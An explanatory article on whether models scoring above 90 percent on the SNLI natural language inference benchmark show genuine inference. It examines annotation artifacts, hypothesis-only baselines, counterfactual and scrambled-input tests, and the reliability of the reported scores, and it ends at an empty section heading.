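# Does accuracy above 90 percent on the SNLI benchmark show genuine inference ability?

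## The SNLI benchmark and its reported scores

In natural language inference (NLI), also called recognizing textual entailment, a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It must assume the premise is true and pick one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis follows, contradiction if the hypothesis cannot be true, and neutral if the hypothesis could be true or false. Researchers use the task to test language understanding, reasoning that someone who knows what a sentence means should know what follows from it.

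The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) is one of the most widely used datasets for the task. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced this collection of some 570,000 English sentence pairs in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Since 2018, systems trained on SNLI have labelled more than 90 percent of its test pairs correctly. How much that accuracy shows about their ability to draw inferences depends largely on what the pairs look like and how they were created.

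The Stanford NLP Group's official web page, *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, shows a few examples. The hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport" follows from the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing", so the label is entailment. The premise "An older and younger man smiling" is paired with "Two men are smiling and laughing at the cats playing on the floor", and the label is neutral because the premise neither mentions cats nor rules them out. A third premise describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, and its hypothesis, "A man is driving down a lonely road", is labeled contradiction. A race in one place does not stop anyone from driving down a lonely road somewhere else, so this label may puzzle a newcomer. It results from how the Stanford researchers collected the data.

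### From photo captions to labelled pairs

Earlier NLI datasets were too small for neural networks. The Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges each supplied fewer than a thousand examples, and SICK, a 2014 dataset, had 4,500 training pairs. To build a larger one, Bowman and colleagues took premises from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for 30,000 photographs. They hired about 2,500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to write the hypotheses.

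Each worker saw a photograph's caption, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions for it: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction hypotheses, with the original caption as the premise. The instructions gave the example "Two dogs are running through a field." Its true alternative was "There are animals outdoors", and its possible one was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." The false one was "The pets are sitting on a couch", because the dogs cannot run and sit at once. This single example also influenced the sentences workers wrote.

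Workers started with a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. When they needed a false caption, they wrote one deliberately, and whatever habits people have when they do that ended up in the hypothesis. The procedure also made the three labels about equally common, so a system that guesses at random gets about a third of the pairs right.

For about a tenth of the pairs, including all those in the test and development sets, Bowman and colleagues collected four more labels from a closed group of about 30 trusted workers. If at least three of the five labels, counting the writer's own, agreed, that label became the gold label, which is treated as the correct answer. About 2 percent of these pairs had no majority, and the standard evaluation leaves them out. *Atomic-SNLI* (Huang, 2026) reports 9,824 labelled pairs in the test set and 9,842 in the development set, which researchers use to check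 progress while building a model.

The researchers put each original caption into only one of the training, development and test sets, so no test premise appears in training. They do not describe separating the workers in the same way, so one worker's phrasing may appear in both the training and test sets.

### One scene, two sentences

The race-car pair is a contradiction because both sentences are supposed to describe the same photograph. Bowman and colleagues adopted this rule to fix a problem in earlier datasets. In their example, one sentence describes a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other describes a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same event and neutral if they may describe different events, so without the rule either label is reasonable.

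Either policy causes problems when applied to every kind of text. Unless we assume that two sentences describe the same event, hardly any everyday sentences contradict each other, and only sweeping universal statements do. If we do assume it, unrelated sentences count as contradictions. Bowman and colleagues point out that a report of Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court would then contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today", since one event cannot be both. The problem is smaller with captions because, given a premise about a dog lying in the grass, a worker can safely assume that the dog is the main thing in the picture and that any dog in the hypothesis is the same dog.

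The SNLI labels therefore indicate whether the second caption is true of a picture if the first caption is true of that same picture, which is narrower than the general definition of NLI suggests. A careful reader who did not know this same-picture rule and required strict logical incompatibility would label many of the contradictions neutral and score badly.

### The official table

The Stanford NLP Group keeps an informal table of published test results, with the last entry dating from 2021. The group invites only papers that match or beat the best score so far, so the table shows top scores more than typical performance.

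The 2015 entry that scored 78.2 percent was a simple classifier with no neural network. Bowman and colleagues gave it features measuring how many words the two sentences share and how much they differ in length. Other features recorded the words and two-word sequences in the hypothesis, and pairs of words, one from each sentence, with the same part of speech. Accuracy fell to 50.4 percent when the researchers removed every feature that named a particular word, which suggests that the classifier relied mostly on vocabulary. After only 100 training examples, its strongest cues already included the link from "playing" in the premise to "outside" in the hypothesis, which works because most of the photographed scenes are outdoors.

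The next networks compared the two sentences word by word. ESIM, a model from 2016, aligns each word of one sentence with related words in the other before classifying the pair. Combined with a second network that follows grammatical structure, it reached 88.6 percent. Later models used pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict words in large amounts of ordinary text and then trains on the labelled pairs, a step called fine-tuning. OpenAI's first GPT model scored 89.9 percent this way in 2018. The first entry above 90 percent, in the same year, was an ensemble (several trained networks whose answers are combined). *Explicit Contextual Semantics for Text Comprehension* (2018) reports that a single large version of Google's BERT model, with added information about who does what to whom, outscored all the ensembles.

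| System | Year | Training accuracy (%) | Listed test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-feature classifier | 2015 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| ESIM with syntactic network | 2016 | 93.5 | 88.6 |
| First GPT | 2018 | 96.6 | 89.9 |
| Ensemble of recurrent networks | 2018 | 95.0 | 90.1 |
| BERT-large with semantic roles | 2019 | 95.7 | 91.3 |
| MT-DNN (BERT trained on several tasks) | 2019 | 97.2 | 91.6 |
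| SemBERT | 2019 | 94.4 | 91.9 |
| CA-MTL | 2020 | 92.6 | 92.1 |
| RoBERTa-large with self-explaining layer | 2020 | not given | 92.3 |
| EFL with RoBERTa-large | 2021 | not given | 93.1 |

Accuracy rose by 11.9 points between 2015 and 2018 and by 3.0 points over the next three years. The number of misclassified test pairs fell from about 2,140 to about 970, and then to about 680.

The top entry, EFL, needs a correction. EFL is the method Wang, Fang and colleagues introduced in *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner* (2021). It recasts other tasks as inference problems. To classify a film review, for example, the model judges whether the review entails a sentence such as "This indicates positive user sentiment". SNLI is already an inference task, so there is nothing to recast, and Wang and colleagues note that in such cases their method reduces to standard fine-tuning. For SNLI they added training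 data. They trained RoBERTa-large, a 2019 relative of BERT with 355 million parameters, first on MultiNLI and then on SNLI. MultiNLI is a 2018 dataset collected in the same way as SNLI but from many kinds of text.

They also write in the caption to the SNLI results that the figures come from full development sets, and they list 9,842 evaluation pairs, the size of SNLI's development set. So 93.1 is very probably a development score that the official table lists as a test score. The two sets come from the same process, and their scores are unlikely to differ much, but the clearest test figures are a little lower. Huang ran four openly available models, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, on the 9,824 test pairs and got between 91.4 and 92.4 percent. The lowest score came from a compact six-layer network.

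Wang and colleagues' score of 93.1 is about half a point higher than ordinary fine-tuning of the same model achieves. They report a much larger gain because they put ordinary fine-tuning at 77.6, far below other published results. Gao, Fisch and Chen's *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (2020) gives 92.6 for RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on all of SNLI. Both papers put the score for always choosing the most common label at 33.8, so they probably used the same pairs.

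### The 94.7 percent result

The highest published SNLI score, 94.7 percent, is newer than the official table. *First Train to Generate, then Generate to Train* (Banerjee, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024), a preprint from the company United We Care, reports this score for a system called UnitedSynT5. *Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, 2025) still cites it as the best result on SNLI.

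Banerjee and colleagues enlarged the training set by having a language model write a new hypothesis for each of about 522,000 training examples, given the premise, the desired label and two worked examples. They discarded any hypothesis that duplicated existing data or whose intended label differed from a second model's prediction, and kept 467,683. They then wrote a label into each new hypothesis to form statements such as "the hypothesis such-and-such is a contradiction of the premise", and trained a classifier on these statements and the original human-written pairs. A version with 335 million parameters scored 93.5 percent, and one with 3 billion scored 94.7 percent.

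It is less clear which data the 94.7 score was measured on. The results section labels the numbers test accuracy, but the passage on evaluation mentions only "the original SNLI dataset" and names no split. In the step-by-step algorithm, the final evaluation uses the same symbol as the dataset that the first step divides into 521,898 and 27,469 examples. Those add up to 549,367, the exact size of SNLI's labelled training set. Taken literally, the algorithm tests the model on its own training data. This is most likely loose notation, but a score of 94.7 is consistent with either reading, since the pretrained models in the official table have training accuracies between 92.6 and 97.2.

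The format of the test pairs is also unclear. Banerjee and colleagues describe a true-or-false task in which every pair appears three times, once with each label, yet their algorithm produces one version per pair, with the pair's own label, and their classifier has three outputs instead of two. If test hypotheses had carried their correct labels, the model could have read off the answer and would be expected to score near 100 percent, so the reported 94.7 percent is evidence against that leak. Still, a reader cannot tell from the paper what the model saw at test time, and the 94.7 percent is best treated as provisional until the format is explained more clearly. The wider argument does not depend on this figure, because several independent groups have found accuracies of 91 to 93 percent.

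### How much of a score is luck

A model's score would change slightly if the test set were a different sample of similar pairs. If the model's true accuracy is p and the test has n independent pairs, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.93 and n = 9,824, the standard error is about 0.0026, or 0.26 percentage points, so a conventional 95 percent interval extends roughly half a point to either side of the measured score.

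The pairs are not quite independent. Huang counts only 3,323 distinct premises in the test set, about three pairs to each, and a model that misreads a premise may get all three wrong. With m pairs per premise and a correlation ρ between their errors, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. A correlation of 0.1 would raise the standard error to 0.28 points. In the extreme case where a model gets either all or none of each premise's pairs right, the standard error would be 0.44 points.

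Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this suggests, because all models are scored on the same test set and only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If such pairs make up 4 percent of the test set, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 points. The step from 91.6 to 91.9 in the official table could then easily be chance. The step from 90.1 to 92.3 is unlikely to be chance, as is the 1.6-point gap between 93.1 and 94.7 if both were sound test scores.

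Scores also vary with differences in training, which this formula leaves out. For RoBERTa-large fine-tuned on SNLI, Banerjee and colleagues report 91.7, Gao and colleagues report 92.6, and *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) reports 93.12. These scores for the same model span 1.4 points, nearly as much as the gain in the official table between 2019 and 2021. Ranking systems by tenths of a point at this level therefore means little, though they clearly score above 90 percent.

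### What "genuine inference ability" could mean

People who argue over SNLI scores often have different abilities in mind, and three of them are worth keeping apart.

(a) *Predicting labels on similar pairs.* A model has this ability if it picks the label most people would pick for a new caption and a new hypothesis written under the same instructions. The test score measures this almost directly, with the precision given by the sampling error above. The main complication is label quality, since individual annotators matched the gold label only 89.0 percent of the time.

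(b) *Judging what follows from what across ordinary English* includes news reports, contracts and conversation, with negation, numbers, time and reported speech, and the two sentences need not describe the same photograph. Bowman and colleagues wanted NLI to test domain-general approaches to meaning. Semantic theory sets a demanding standard for this. As Ignatev and colleagues explain, it treats entailment as a relation between the situations in which sentences are true, whereas the usual NLI task compares two texts, though the proper definition is disputed.

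(c) *Reaching the answer by relating the premise to the hypothesis.* A model fails to do this if it relies on a shortcut, meaning a rule that works on the benchmark but isn't the ability being tested. In an early example, the 2015 models all wrongly predicted that "A young girl throws sand toward the ocean" entails "A girl can't stand the ocean", presumably because "throws" and "can't stand" appear in similar contexts. They also all had trouble when the premise was "A woman prepares ingredients for a bowl of soup" and the hypothesis was "A soup bowl prepares a woman", which puts words from the premise in the wrong roles.

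A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It could predict SNLI labels very accurately from the habits of caption writers and have neither of the other two. It could also relate premise to hypothesis but do so poorly, or do so well only for photo captions. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), for example, reports that fine-tuned models generally reach human accuracy on held-out pairs of the kind they trained on, but that BERT's accuracy drops significantly on inferences of a different kind.

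Hiding the premise from a model tests whether (a) is possible without (c). Running a trained model on another dataset tests (b). A poor result there does not affect (a), and it may reflect a different rule for labelling cases like the boat sinking in another ocean as much as a failure to reason. Disagreement among annotators limits how high a score on (a) can meaningfully go.

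## Tests that hide or scramble part of the input

In 2018, several researchers at about the same time trained classifiers on SNLI hypotheses alone, without the captions they were paired with. These hypothesis-only models were roughly twice as accurate as a classifier that always picks the most common label. They should have done no better than that classifier, because a hypothesis such as "A woman is sleeping" doesn't reveal whether it follows from a caption the model has never seen.

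In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText on SNLI hypotheses without their premises. FastText is an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as a collection of words and two-word sequences. It labelled 67.0 percent of the test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3 percent for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9 percent on the kinds of text it had trained on and 52.3 percent on other kinds, compared with about 35 percent for the most common label. Two classifiers with other designs did about as well, so the result does not depend on fastText.

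Some of those correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a fraction k of the hypotheses fully reveal their label and the classifier guesses among the three labels for the rest. Its expected accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/3, which equals 0.67 when k is about 0.5. Real clues vary in strength, but the classifier scores as if about half the SNLI test pairs could be labeled with certainty from the hypothesis alone.

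### Clues in words and sentence length

Gururangan and colleagues call these clues annotation artifacts: patterns left by the way people wrote the data that give away the label. To find them, they ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if the two were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

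A PMI of zero means the word does not help predict the label. When the three labels are equally common, the ratio inside the logarithm is at most 3, which it reaches when a word occurs under only one label. Rare words can reach 3 by chance, so the researchers added 100 to every count before computing PMI. A word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, then counts as occurring in 105 contradictions, 100 entailments and 100 neutral hypotheses, and drops far down the ranking.

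Words that point to entailment are general, such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which workers probably used to replace "dog", "guitar" and "beach". "Some" and "at least" replace exact numbers. Neutral hypotheses add plausible details that the caption doesn't mention, such as "tall", "sad" or "favorite", or give a reason with "because". Contradictions contain "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". They also contain "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity in a photograph, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Some of these patterns probably come from the instructions, where a worked example about two dogs used "animals" and "outdoors" in its true caption and gave a reason in its possible one.

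The length of a hypothesis also helps predict its label. The median neutral hypothesis has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60 percent of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with 12 or more are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Workers seem to have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. 8.8 percent of entailed hypotheses use only words that are in the premise, compared with 0.2 percent of the others. A model that is given both sentences can use this last pattern, but a hypothesis-only model cannot.

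No single word predicts the label for much of SNLI. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, counted words in about a third of the training data. "Sleeping" occurs 1,747 times there, and 84 percent of the time the label is contradiction. The sample has roughly 44,500 contradictions, so only 3 or 4 percent of them contain the word. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, reverse this relationship when they write that 90 percent of SNLI's contradictions contain a form of "sleep". The figure close to 90 percent is the share of "sleep" hypotheses that are contradictions.

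Artifacts do not make the labels wrong. The statement that a woman is sleeping contradicts the statement that she is hiking, and a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the problem to the distribution of examples, which leans towards certain kinds of entailment, contradiction and neutral statement.

### Hypothesis-only models on ten datasets

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. They gave only the hypotheses to InferSent, a recurrent network then competitive on SNLI, and it scored 69.0 percent on SNLI. They mention that Masatoshi Tsuchiya had reported similar findings the same year, and that a Stanford course project had independently noticed the problem in SNLI.

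The hypothesis-only model was more accurate than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. The gain was largest on SNLI, at 34.7 points. It was about 21 points on SPR, about 20 on MultiNLI, and less than 7 on the other three. For SNLI and MultiNLI, people wrote hypotheses to fit a label. For the other eight datasets, people judged existing pairs, or software converted data from another task into inference pairs.

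The results for SNLI and MultiNLI suggest that having people write hypotheses to fit a given label causes the problem, but results from other datasets make this less certain. Software generated SPR's hypotheses from templates, yet the hypothesis-only model gained as much there as on MultiNLI. The four datasets on which the model gained nothing are also the four smallest, with between 3,400 and 10,000 pairs, compared with 550,000 in SNLI. A network may need more examples than these datasets contain to learn which words go with which label. Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend by how the datasets were built. They found that one of the small datasets also uses photo captions, but its words are spread much more evenly over the labels than those in SNLI. This supports the view that captions themselves don't cause the problem.

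A high hypothesis-only score can also reflect real knowledge. In some SPR pairs, the hypothesis is that a participant in an event was sentient. The model correctly accepted this for "experts" and rejected it for "the campaign", as most people could without reading the premise. Few SNLI pairs are like this, because people can't use general knowledge to work out whether someone in a photograph is asleep.

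### Easy and Hard test pairs

These clues matter for the 90 percent scores only if models that see both sentences also use them. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into an Easy subset, containing the pairs their fastText classifier got right without the premise, and a Hard subset, containing those it got wrong. They trained three of the stronger models of the time on the ordinary training set and scored them on each subset.

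| Model | Full test set (%) | Easy (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention model (DAM) | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 |

All three models scored more than 20 points lower on the Hard pairs. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts and that the field had overestimated their success.

The models in the table all scored below 90 percent overall. For the later ones, simple arithmetic sets a limit on how much these clues can explain. Let A be a model's accuracy on the whole test set, E its accuracy on the Easy pairs and H its accuracy on the Hard pairs. The Easy subset holds 67 percent of the pairs, so

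A = 0.67E + 0.33H, and therefore H = (A − 0.67E) / 0.33.

H is smallest when the model gets every Easy pair right (E = 1). For the 93.1 percent at the top of the official table, H ≥ (0.931 − 0.67) / 0.33 = 0.79, so a model with that score must label at least 79 percent of the Hard pairs correctly. The 93.1 is very probably a development score, however. The highest score in the table that is clearly a test score is 92.3 percent, which gives a minimum of 77 percent.

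The fastText classifier scores zero on the Hard pairs by definition, while random guessing would score about 33 percent. A model that got every Easy pair right and guessed on the Hard ones would reach 78 percent overall, so the clues fastText uses cannot account for accuracy above 90 percent.

A stronger hypothesis-only model changes the numbers only a little. Proebsting and Poliak fine-tuned BERT on hypotheses alone, and it labeled 72 percent of SNLI pairs correctly. If 72 percent of the test set can be answered from the hypothesis alone, a model scoring 93.1 percent overall must still get at least 75 percent of the other 28 percent right.

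### How far the Hard subset can be trusted

The bound rules out only one family of shortcuts. Hard means only that one simple classifier failed. Gururangan and colleagues warn that Hard pairs may have artifacts of their own. For example, if someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then occurs mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a clue to those labels. The bound also doesn't rule out clues that depend on both sentences, such as how many words they share.

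The drop from Easy to Hard is also weaker evidence that a model relies on wording alone than it may seem. A classifier that uses typical wording often fails to predict the gold label when that label is mistaken or debatable, or when the pair is unusual, so such pairs are more common in the Hard subset. Even a reader who paid full attention to both sentences would probably do somewhat worse on it. Nor does a correct answer on an Easy pair show that the model used the wording clue, because a model that compared the sentences would give the same answer.

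Separating the two explanations requires pairs in which the clue points one way and the premise another.

### Changing the premise and keeping the hypothesis

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, fine-tuned one version of RoBERTa on SNLI hypotheses alone, which scored 70 percent on the test set, and another on full pairs, which scored 91 percent. They then chose test pairs that either the hypothesis-only version or a simple model based on word sequences had labeled correctly, and rewrote each premise by hand so that a different label became correct.

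One researcher rewrote the premises of 300 SNLI pairs to change their labels, 50 for each possible change, and the other labelled the new pairs without seeing the intended answers. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.78, where 1 is perfect. In one original pair, a girl walks an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the new premise, she sits on an ox that carries her across the Sahara, so the same hypothesis now follows.

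| Original label | New label | Accuracy of full RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76 |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76 |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42 |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78 |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90 |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78 |

The average accuracy is 73 percent. A model that ignored the premise would keep its old answer and get almost all of these pairs wrong. The word-sequence model scored only 16 percent, even though it saw both sentences. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong hypothesis-only result shows only that full models might be ignoring the premise. They describe using the premise as necessary for inference but do not claim that it is sufficient.

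Their results also show the effect of the clues. They report that the model's accuracy was consistently above 70 percent, except when a neutral hypothesis became an entailed one, where it fell to 42 percent. These hypotheses contain added details and reasons, and the model often failed to accept them even when the new premise supported them. With 50 pairs the standard error is about 7 points, so the true figure could be between the high twenties and the mid-fifties, which is still well below the accuracy on the other label changes. The 73 percent average is 18 points below the model's ordinary test score. Some of that loss may come from the editing, since the new premises are not ordinary photo captions and one person wrote them all.

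Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the idea in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They replaced each premise with one drawn at random from another pair, which should nearly always make the correct label neutral, and counted how often a model that had first answered entailment or contradiction changed its answer. Twelve models fine-tuned on MultiNLI changed their answers only 46.9 to 81.8 percent of the time. Models fine-tuned on RTE, a much smaller dataset with weaker hypothesis clues, changed theirs at least 97 percent of the time. Strong clues did not always lower this rate, however. On question-answering datasets where models could often find the answer from part of the input, models trained on the full input still responded to the swap more than 95 percent of the time.

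These results exclude SNLI because the method does not work on it. When Elazar and colleagues checked 50 randomly matched SNLI pairs by hand, neutral was the right label for only 70 percent. In one pair, the premise describes a man pointing at a chalkboard, and the hypothesis describes a person with a big bag walking over rough ground. Under SNLI's rule that both sentences describe the same picture, this is a contradiction, so a model that kept answering "contradiction" after the swap might be right. The MultiNLI figures are the nearest substitute. Hypothesis clues are stronger in SNLI, so there is little reason to expect SNLI models to do much better.

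A model can also pass the swap test just by measuring word overlap. A random premise shares few words with the hypothesis, so such a model would change its answer as it should. HANS, a challenge set built to detect reliance on overlap, is a better test for this problem.

Two models can have the same benchmark score and differ greatly in how much they depend on the premise. When Elazar and colleagues added mismatched pairs to the training data of T5-large, a Google language model, the share of answers that changed after a swap rose from 71.5 to 99.7 percent, while accuracy on the ordinary MultiNLI development set stayed at 89.3 percent.

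### Premises that say nothing

In 2025, Ignatev and colleagues used the Easy and Hard subsets to test whether inference from pictures would avoid clues in the text. They turned each premise into an image with a generator such as DALL-E 3, then compared the image with the hypothesis in one of two ways. In the first, GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, chooses a label based on the image and the hypothesis. In the second, a smaller model scores how well each of a premise's hypotheses matches the image, then labels the best match as entailment and the worst as contradiction. Neither version is fine-tuned on SNLI. The comparison used 276 Easy and 285 Hard hypotheses.

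| System | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Easy, empty premise (%) | Hard, empty premise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa fine-tuned for NLI | 98.9 | 83.1 | 51.4 | 28.1 |
| GPT-4o on text | 96.3 | 85.6 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o on DALL-E images | 90.6 | 74.7 | 45.5 | 37.0 |
| Image similarity, DALL-E images | 70.3 | 69.1 | 42.0 | 29.8 |
| Word overlap | 39.1 | 44.6 | not tested | not tested |

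RoBERTa scores 83.1 percent on Hard pairs, close to the lower bound. Weighting its two scores by 67 and 33 percent gives 93.7 percent overall, close to published results for the full test set. The sample is small, and the Hard score has a standard error of about 2 points, but the result suggests that a modern fine-tuned model scores a few points above the lower bound.

The other rows suggest that not every drop comes from a learned shortcut. GPT-4o with images lost 15.9 points on the Hard pairs, about the same as RoBERTa's 15.8, even though it was not fine-tuned on SNLI. Most of its loss was on neutral pairs, where accuracy fell from 79.5 to 42.8 percent. An image has to show details that a caption leaves open. If a caption says three men are standing by some water, the image must show a lake, a river or the sea, so a hypothesis that mentions a lake looks true or false rather than neutral.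 So at least part of the gap between Easy and Hard comes from the pairs themselves and affects systems that never learned SNLI's patterns from its training set. GPT-4o's pretraining data may have included SNLI, which would make this comparison less reliable.

To measure this more directly, Ignatev and colleagues replaced every premise with "Something is happening." RoBERTa still matched the original label on 51.4 percent of the Easy pairs and 28.1 percent of the Hard ones. The researchers take the 23.3-point gap as an estimate of how strongly the model depends on the hypothesis. The gap was 12.2 points for the image method using similarity and 8.5 points for the one using GPT-4o.

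Even an unbiased system would show some gap. When the premise is empty, the correct answer is almost always neutral. The accuracies reported for each label imply that about 88 of the 276 Easy hypotheses and 70 of the 285 Hard ones were originally labeled neutral. A system that always answered neutral would match 32 percent of the original Easy labels and 25 percent of the Hard ones, a gap of 7 points. GPT-4o's gap of 8.5 points is barely larger than that, whereas RoBERTa's 23.3 is much larger.

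Elazar and colleagues raise another difficulty with tests of this kind. When a full model receives an input unlike anything in its training data, its answer may reflect the strangeness of the input as much as the way the model normally works. Their concern was with giving the model the hypothesis alone. A contentless premise such as "Something is happening" is less odd, but few captions read like that. RoBERTa may therefore work differently when the premise is useless than when it is informative. On the same Easy pairs, its accuracy was 98.9 percent with the real premise and 51.4 percent without it, so its answers clearly depend on the premise.

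Word overlap, which ranks hypotheses by how many words and phrases they share with the premise, scored 44.6 percent on the Hard pairs and 39.1 percent on the Easy ones. Ignatev and colleagues suspect that the Hard subset is more open to an overlap shortcut, though it has fewer hypothesis clues. The 5.5-point difference is only about 1.3 standard errors in samples of this size and could be chance. Even so, word overlap beats random guessing on the Hard pairs without using the meaning of either sentence, which confirms that these pairs are not free of shortcuts.

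### Scrambled word order

Some tests hide the premise entirely. Others shuffle the words, which keeps every word but destroys the grammar, to test whether a model can still label sentence pairs correctly without information about who did what to whom.

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, trained models on MultiNLI and tested them on several datasets, including SNLI. They left out pairs with very short sentences and made 100 scrambled versions of each remaining test pair, shuffling the premise and hypothesis separately so that no word stayed in its place. RoBERTa-large labelled 88.3 percent of the normal SNLI test pairs correctly. For 98.8 percent of pairs, it labelled at least one of the 100 scrambled versions correctly.

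The second number means very little, because a system that guessed at random among three labels would almost certainly hit the right one at least once in 100 attempts. The share of scrambles that the model labelled correctly is more useful. It was 76.0 percent for pairs the model got right in normal order, and 40.7 percent for pairs it first got wrong but labelled correctly in at least one scramble. Together these figures imply that scrambling each pair once at random would lower accuracy from 88 to about 72 percent. The model was also confident in its answers on the scrambled pairs, which is evidence against guessing.

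A model that looked only at which words were present would give every scramble the same label as the original, and RoBERTa does not do this consistently. Older networks came closer. InferSent, for instance, kept the correct label in 82.4 percent of scrambles, though it labeled only 56.0 percent of the original SNLI pairs correctly. Sinha and colleagues also found that RoBERTa and its relatives accepted more scrambles when words landed near the parts of speech that usually surround them, which suggests that these models recover some structure from the scrambled words.

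The paper's comparison with people favours the model. Two experts labelled 200 scrambled MultiNLI pairs and got 58.1 and 37.8 percent right, whereas RoBERTa got all of them right because the researchers had picked only scrambles that it labelled correctly. Half of the scrambles came from pairs that RoBERTa had got wrong in normal order. On the other half, the experts scored 64.9 and 41.1 percent. People do find the task hard, but this sample cannot be used to measure how much the model outperforms them.

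Models for other tasks show the same tolerance. *Out of Order* (2020) reports that shuffling individual words lowered the confidence of BERT-based models by only about 2 percent on five tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. A model trained to spot ungrammatical sentences was far more sensitive to the shuffling.

These results do not necessarily show that the models cannot use word order, for two reasons. First, the models were not trained on scrambled text, so they had no chance to learn how to respond to it. Second, when Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be uncertain about scrambled pairs, the share of SNLI pairs with at least one accepted scramble fell from 98.3 to 32.9 percent, while accuracy on normal pairs rose slightly, from 88.2 to 88.8 percent. The high accuracy on normal pairs evidently did not depend on giving confident answers to scrambled ones.

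The other reason is that word order often repeats what the words already convey. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, took subjects, verbs and objects from real sentences, stripped their grammatical endings and showed them to people in random order. Given "chew", "bone" and "dog", for example, a reader can easily tell that the dog does the chewing. English speakers identified the doer about 89 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that grammar is needed to identify the doer in at most 10 to 15 percent of such clauses. Longer sentences with several phrases would be harder to reassemble, so these figures do not apply directly to whole captions.

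Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, tested whether this explains the models' behaviour. They trained a model to put scrambled sentences back in order and used it to estimate how much each scramble revealed about the original. It restored 95 percent of sentences like "Sam throws the rock" and 51 percent of sentences like "Sam beats John", where either man could be the winner. RoBERTa kept its answer after scrambling more often when the original order was easy to recover. On RTE, the task closest to SNLI, it kept its answer at a rate near chance when the order was hard to recover. The average effect over seven tasks is imprecise, with an interval that just includes zero. SNLI was not one of the seven.

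High accuracy on a scrambled test set therefore does not show whether a model can use word order when it matters. A model that fails on the pairs where order matters could still score high, because those pairs are too rare in SNLI to change the total much. Pairs that use the same words in different roles, such as the 2015 pair in which a soup bowl prepares a woman, can show whether a model has this weakness.

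### Deleted words

Talman and colleagues deleted every word of a given class from the data. They used MultiNLI, where BERT normally scored 83.7 percent, and ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to invent hypotheses that a model would get wrong. They did not test SNLI.

| Words deleted or kept in MultiNLI | Damaged training data (%) | Damaged test data (%) | Both damaged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nouns deleted | 80.7 | 69.8 | 73.4 |
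| All verbs deleted | 81.4 | 74.0 | 76.3 |
| Only nouns and verbs kept | 71.1 | 52.9 | 61.3 |

Deleting nouns from the first part of the ANLI test set cut RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 73.8 to 43.7 percent, and shuffling single words cut it to 35.5, close to chance. Talman and colleagues infer that MultiNLI contains artifacts that remain after words are deleted or shuffled, and that ANLI has fewer of them. In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Shalom Lappin takes the results to suggest that BERT relies mainly on surface patterns and statistical cues rather than on deeper reasoning about word meaning.

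The results with damaged training data only weakly support that reading. BERT had already learned a great deal about nouns in pretraining, so fine-tuning on sentences without nouns can still teach it what the three labels mean, and it can then apply them to complete sentences. Talman and colleagues mention this kind of prior knowledge as a possible explanation.

Damaged test data gives stronger evidence, but a sentence can keep some of its meaning after it loses its nouns. For example, BERT correctly labelled the premise "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a" as a contradiction, and "not all" does still contradict "every single." Other pairs have lost nearly all their meaning, so a correct answer must come from luck or from clues. The accuracies include both kinds of pair, so the 69.8 percent does not measure the share of MultiNLI that shortcuts alone can solve.

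### Pairs written by language models

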